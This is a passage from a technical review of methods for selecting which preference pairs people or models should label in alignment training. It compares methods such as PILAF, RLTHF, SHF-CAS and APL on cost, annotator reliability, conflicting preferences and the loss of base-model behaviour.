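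The share of prompts that the base model handled well but the trained policy handles badly shows how much existing good behaviour was lost in training. A net score can hide this loss, because a policy that fixes 40 responses and breaks 40 others shows no change. The test also has to be large enough to catch rare failures. If training breaks one in 200 good responses, a test with 300 prompts that the base model handled well has a 78% chance of including at least one failure, and a test with 600 has a 95% chance.

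Few of the experiments on selection report these measurements:

| Work | KL from the starting model | General abilities, before and after | Existing good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| PILAF | Yes | No | No |
| Asghari and colleagues | No | No | No |
| ActiveUltraFeedback | No | Yes | Partly, through a test of truthfulness |
| RLTHF | No | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues (SHF-CAS) | No | No | No |
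| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | No | Yes, on seven benchmarks | Partly, through a count of empty responses in one run |
| Kim and colleagues (BALIGN) | No | Yes, on five benchmarks | No |

Liu and colleagues compare the trained policy's probabilities with the gold reward, but this measures agreement with the gold model, not distance from the base model. To test whether SHF-CAS preserves the base model better than random selection does, they would need to compare policies that have made similar gains in safety or helpfulness. Otherwise a method could appear to preserve the base model better simply because the policy had learned less.

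## What the methods assume about data, models and annotators

Few experiments on selection measure what training does to a model's other abilities, and nearly all of them also take a good deal for granted about the examples, the reward model and the people doing the labelling. The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | What picks the example | What gets a label | Who supplied the labels | Baseline | Reported saving | General abilities checked |
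|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal design (Shen and colleagues) | Expected information about the reward weights | Response pairs | Gold reward models | Random selection and five other rules | Learning curves only | No |
| PILAF (Feng and colleagues) | Generates pairs along the direction of training | Response pairs | A reward model | Ordinary sampling and two other methods | About 40% of labels, inferred | No |
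| Information-directed exploration (Asghari and colleagues) | Variance across 100 reward heads | One pair from 16 responses | A larger reward model | Offline training on random pairs | Over 90% of labels, for the whole algorithm | No |
| DRTS and DeltaUCB (Melikidze and colleagues) | Large predicted quality gap | One pair from 30 responses | Qwen3-235B | Random selection and six other rules | Up to five-sixths of pairs, for DPO | Yes |
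| RLTHF (Xu and colleagues) | AI label that the reward model contradicts | Pairs with an AI label | A reward model's preferences | Random corrections, and labels for every pair | 93–94% of labels | No |
| SHF-CAS (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues) | Conflict between base model and proxy reward | All eight responses to a prompt | A gold reward model or GPT-4o | Random selection | None given, but better scores with equal labels | No |
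| APL (Muldrew and colleagues) | Entropy, then implicit reward gap | Response pairs | GPT-4 | Random selection | Win rates 1–6 points higher | Only in Oh and colleagues' later test |

The savings can't be ranked because each is measured against a different baseline. Asghari and colleagues compare a new training algorithm with an old one, while Xu and colleagues compare partial labelling with labelling everything. A model supplied the labels in every row.

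### Failures that never enter the pool

A harmful response that was never sampled has no score, so no selection rule can pick it. A better rule only changes which of the sampled responses people see.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain kind of prompt once in 10,000 tries. A developer who samples eight responses to each of 1,000 such prompts has a 55% chance of finding at least one harmful answer. If the rate is one in a million, the chance is 0.8%, but a model that answers a million of these prompts a day would give about one harmful answer daily.

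Sampling settings can exclude some responses. Asghari and colleagues pick each token from the policy's five most likely options, so a response that needs a less likely token can't enter their pool. A deployed model that samples more freely could still produce that response. Methods that keep sampling from the current policy may find a rare failure later if training makes it more common, but by then the policy has already begun to learn it.

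The developer can widen the pool with prompts from people who try to provoke failures, or with responses from other models. The drawback of using other models' responses is that some labels will go to text the policy would never write.

A rule can also neglect examples that are in the pool. *FEAST* (2026) compares ways to choose tasks for training a language model by reinforcement learning, without human labels. With random selection, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from 1.5% to 34.2% on logic problems. With an adaptive rule called ADS, it finished 32.8 points lower, having learned almost no logic. *FEAST* attributes this to such rules repeatedly favouring skills that already produce useful feedback. Reserving some labels for random examples from every subject would protect against similar neglect in alignment training.

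### What each signal misses

Every rule uses something the developer can calculate as a stand-in for error, and each stand-in has its own gaps:

- D-optimal design misses errors caused by features that the reward model's last layer doesn't represent, because it measures uncertainty only about the weights on existing features.
- PILAF gives little extra attention to faults unrelated to the direction in which training has already moved the policy.
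- Ensemble variance misses errors that all the heads share.
- Rules that seek large quality gaps can pass over a harmful response that the ensemble rates almost as highly as a safe one.
- RLTHF misses labelling errors that the reward model has learned to repeat.
- Conflict-aware sampling misses errors on which the base model and the proxy reward agree.
- APL can miss pairs in which one response is clearly better but the policy has no strong preference.

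Even when a signal finds a real disagreement, settling it may not be useful. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) studies decisions in which an AI scores several aspects of a case and a person can rescore some of them. One rule is to ask the person about the aspects on which they and the AI are most likely to disagree. This can waste questions on aspects unrelated to the outcome, and rules that also factored in how well each aspect predicts the outcome consistently did better. Similarly, a base model and a reward model might disagree about bullet points, and labelling those disagreements would do little for safety.

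Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, add a check of this kind. They take the half of the policy's responses on which an ensemble's scores vary most, then keep the half of those with the most influence on the policy. Their measure of influence starts from the effect of one training step. If a model trains on example z with learning rate η, its loss on a validation example z′ changes by roughly

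−η · ∇L(z′) · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss. An example is useful if its gradient points the same way as the validation example's, because training on it then lowers the validation loss. Sun and colleagues add up a scaled version of the product of the two gradients over training. This check also depends on good coverage, because the validation examples have to represent the behaviour the developer cares about.

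### Are people reliable on the selected cases?

Selection can collect the examples that people find hardest to judge. Suppose annotators choose the better response 90% of the time on random pairs, and each correct label improves the model by one unit while each wrong label worsens it by one. A thousand random labels then give a net gain of 900 − 100 = 800 units.

Now suppose that each label on a selected pair has twice the effect, whether the label is right or wrong. If annotators were still 90% accurate, selection would double the gain to 1,600 units. If their accuracy on selected pairs fell to 65%, the gain would be 2 × (650 − 350) = 600 units, less than the 800 from random selection. The two methods break even when accuracy on selected pairs is 70%.

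Asking several people to judge each pair can restore accuracy, but it is expensive. If annotators are 65% accurate and their errors are independent, a majority vote needs 17 annotators to reach 90% accuracy. At Banerjee and colleagues' price of $1.30 per comparison, that is about $22 per pair.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, show how the reliability of judgments can vary with the reward gap. They had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF 12 times each and divided the pairs into five groups by reward gap. In the group with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times on more than half of the pairs, and it agreed with the original human label on 83%. In the group with the smallest gaps, it gave the same answer every time on fewer than 40% of the pairs and agreed with the human label less than half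 the time. Selecting near-ties for annotation would mostly yield pairs like those in the group with the smallest gaps.

Uncertainty across an ensemble doesn't necessarily mean that people will find a case hard to judge. Sun and colleagues had human labellers rate selected responses from 1 to 5, and 84–90% of the ratings matched GPT-4's, depending on the score. This is encouraging, although raters can agree and still be wrong. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as AI responses grow more complex, and suggest that a person could instead check an AI's explanation of why one response is better.

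A developer can test reliability before spending the whole budget. Two people could independently label 200 random pairs and 200 selected ones, which would take 800 labels and cost $1,040. If each person is right with probability a and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Two annotators who make independent errors would agree on 82% of pairs if each is 90% accurate, and on about 55% if each is 65% accurate. That difference is large enough to detect with 200 pairs in each group.

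### Difficult for the model or for people?

Lin, Lu and colleagues also tested whether leaving out the pairs with small gaps improves training. They ranked the HH-RLHF pairs by reward gap, trained reward models on different shares of the data, and used these to train policies with PPO. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with the preferred ones in the dataset. These are the best win rates for each approach:

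| Base model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The best results came from keeping the 40–60% of pairs with the largest gaps. Taking the best of several shares inflates the numbers somewhat, but selection also beat random subsets of the same size at nearly every share. Filtering more heavily generally lowered the win rate, so some of the harder pairs were worth keeping. Lin, Lu and colleagues suspect that with heavier filtering the reward model learns too simple a preference. All the pairs already had labels, so the experiment doesn't show how many labels a developer could avoid buying.

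Most pairs get only one label, and a single vote for a response looks the same whether 55% of people would prefer it or everyone would. Estimating the true share to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes as many as 97 labels for one pair. Having only one label per pair matters less in a large dataset, because the votes on many similar pairs will average out to roughly the right share.

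*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* recommends pairs with a small gap in the policy's implicit reward. These pairs are difficult for the model but may be easy for people, as the duck in the forest was in Tamkin and colleagues' experiment. Pairs that are difficult only for the model are ideal for labelling. Two nearly identical summaries are difficult for both the model and people, so labels on them are mostly noise.

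### Giving unreliable labels less weight

Training can give some labels more weight than others. If annotators make independent errors and each is right with a known probability a, the best weight for a vote is log(a/(1 − a)). This is 2.20 for an annotator who is 90% accurate and 0.62 for one who is 65% accurate, so the first annotator's vote counts about 3.5 times as much as the second's.

Annotators' accuracy is rarely known in advance. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, presented in 2026, Huang, Zong and colleagues estimate it from the labels themselves. Their method infers the most likely true preference and gives more weight to pairs on which annotators agree. They report better alignment than with standard methods. But a developer who combines this method with a rule that selects contested pairs could pay for labels that get little weight in training.

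*Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each comparison by the reliability of its answers. When the model's probabilities are available, the method treats likelier answers as more reliable. This conflicts with SHF-CAS, which looks for cases such as an unlikely response with a high reward. Conformal Feedback Alignment would tend to give less weight to a comparison containing that response, even after a person had labelled it. The weights raised the average rating given by GPT-4o in all 18 combinations of three datasets, three base models and two training methods, but only by 0.3 to 1.6 points out of 100.

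A developer could also choose who labels each example. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) extends D-optimal design to select the annotator along with the conversation. Such a rule could send a difficult question about drug interactions to a pharmacist.

### When people want different things

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, as if all annotators had the same preferences and their choices differed only by chance. Suppose half of the annotators choose a cautious medical answer 90% of the time, and the other half choose a frank one 90% of the time. Overall the choices split 50:50, as they would for two nearly identical answers. A rule that selects pairs with predicted odds close to even will keep selecting such pairs, no matter how many labels have been collected.

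When annotators are evenly split between a cautious answer and a frank one, an ensemble's heads should all predict 50% once they have enough labels, so their variance will fall even though the annotators still disagree. Early on, though, some heads may score the cautious answer higher and others the frank one, which looks the same as uncertainty about a preference that everyone shares. Conflict-aware sampling has a similar problem if the base model learned from one group of people and the reward model from another.

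Average ratings also hide this kind of disagreement, since four ratings of 3 have the same average as ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) predicts a distribution of rewards for each response instead of one number. On data with repeated human ratings, the predicted distributions had several peaks more often when people disagreed strongly. A selection rule could use such a model to detect divided opinion and stop requesting labels that won't settle it. The developer would still have to decide whose preference the policy should follow, or let users choose.

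One person can also want things that conflict, such as a complete answer and a safe one. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses separate preferences for different aspects of quality and favours pairs on which those preferences agree. In a test on data with many conflicts, Llama reached a win score of 1.17 when trained on the selected 20%, compared with 0.95 for a random 20%. Training on the pairs the rule favours least gave 0.45, below the model's score of 0.64 before preference training.

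Avoiding every pair on which goals conflict would leave the model with little guidance on how to balance them. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the goals separate and changes the training step instead. The researchers note that adding up weighted losses can miss updates that would improve every goal at once. Their method adjusts conflicting gradients, and it achieved better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarisation and safety.

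### What selection may cost

Suppose random selection needs R labels to achieve what one selected label achieves. If a label costs c, selection saves money as long as the computation for each selected label costs less than

(R − 1) · c

If human labels cost $1.30 each, a selection rule that halves the number needed saves money as long as running it costs less than $1.30 per label collected. APL may therefore still be affordable with human labelling, even though each cycle takes 20.2 times as long as with random selection. If AI labels cost two cents each, the same rule saves money only if running it costs less than two cents per label.

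Melikidze and colleagues used about 632 GPU hours to generate responses and select pairs for 60,000 prompts. At $4 an hour, that is about four cents per pair, which adds little to the price of a human label but is twice the price of a two-cent AI label. If the selected pairs are so hard that each needs 17 annotators, the computation costs very little compared with the annotation.

### When comparisons repay their cost

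Developers also have to choose between selected comparisons and other kinds of data. In *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons*, Cao and Bayati (2024) work out when a developer should buy comparisons instead of more ordinary labels. They first train a model on labelled examples to find out which features matter. They then show an evaluator predictions from two versions of the model and use the answers to refine its weights. Each answer makes one side of the range of possible weights more likely, and the next question tests the new midpoint.

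The questions get harder for the evaluator as the model improves. Let ε be the distance between a weight and its true value, and suppose the evaluator's accuracy exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to ε^κ. If κ is 0, accuracy stays a fixed amount above chance even close to the true value, and if κ is 1, this margin shrinks in proportion to the distance. Telling a biased coin from a fair one takes about 1/(bias)² tosses, so refining one weight takes about 1/ε^(2κ) comparisons.

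With s relevant features, the method needs on the order of s^(1+κ)/ε^(2κ) comparisons. Ordinary labels with noise σ would take about σ²s/ε². Leaving out constants and logarithms, comparisons are the better purchase when

σ² / s^κ > ε^(2 − 2κ)

Comparisons are therefore most useful when ordinary labels are noisy, few features matter, and evaluators can still tell good predictions from slightly better ones.

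Cao and Bayati tested this by predicting how much money Kickstarter campaigns would raise relative to their goals, using 9,828 features. One approach spent its whole budget on labelled campaigns. The others spent 90% on labels and 10% on comparisons by a simulated evaluator. The table shows R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, averaged over 30 runs:

| Total queries | Labels only | Chosen comparisons, bisection | Chosen comparisons, DPO | Passive comparisons, DPO |
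|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.009 | 0.062 | 0.042 | −0.019 |
| 150 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.071 | 0.057 |
| 250 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.067 | 0.130 |
| 500 | 0.249 | 0.234 | 0.183 | 0.218 |

With 100 queries, replacing ten labels with ten well-chosen comparisons clearly helped. By 250 queries the benefit had disappeared, and at 500 the model would have done better with labels alone. These results assume that a comparison costs the same as a label. If comparisons cost less, they would remain worthwhile at higher query counts.

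The two DPO columns use the same training method, so the difference between them shows the effect of selection. Chosen comparisons beat passive ones at the two smaller budgets but did worse at the two larger ones. Bisection chooses comparisons that test one direction at a time, which suits its own updates but gives DPO a poor basis for fitting all the weights together. Comparisons chosen for one training method can therefore be worse than passive ones for another.

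Cao and Bayati also used three Claude models as evaluators. All three improved the predictions with 100 queries. The weakest, Haiku 4.5, chose correctly 59% of the time with 100 queries but only 52% with 300 or more. With 500 queries, using its comparisons lowered R² from 0.249 to 0.109. Comparisons also can't recover a feature that the first stage missed, however reliable the evaluator is.

### Trials with human labels

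Cao and Bayati collected 500 responses from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some workers estimated how many points were in a square, and others picked the closer of two numbers. The estimates were typically off by about 30. The fitted values imply that workers comparing two numbers chose correctly only about 57% of the time when the midpoint between the numbers was 10 away from the true count.

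In simulations based on these values, combining labels with comparisons still cut the error to 16–45% of what labels alone produced. Labels alone would need roughly 5 to 40 times as many responses to match that. But the workers answered fixed questions, so the step of choosing each question from earlier answers was only simulated. Counting points also has a correct answer, unlike many judgments of helpfulness.

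Four other trials used human labels, but none tested whether human comparisons chosen by a rule produce a better language-model policy than the same number chosen at random. Sun and colleagues collected human ratings, then used GPT-4's ratings for further experiments because the two were so similar. Hakimi and colleagues trained classifiers, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* covered control tasks, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* trained only reward models.
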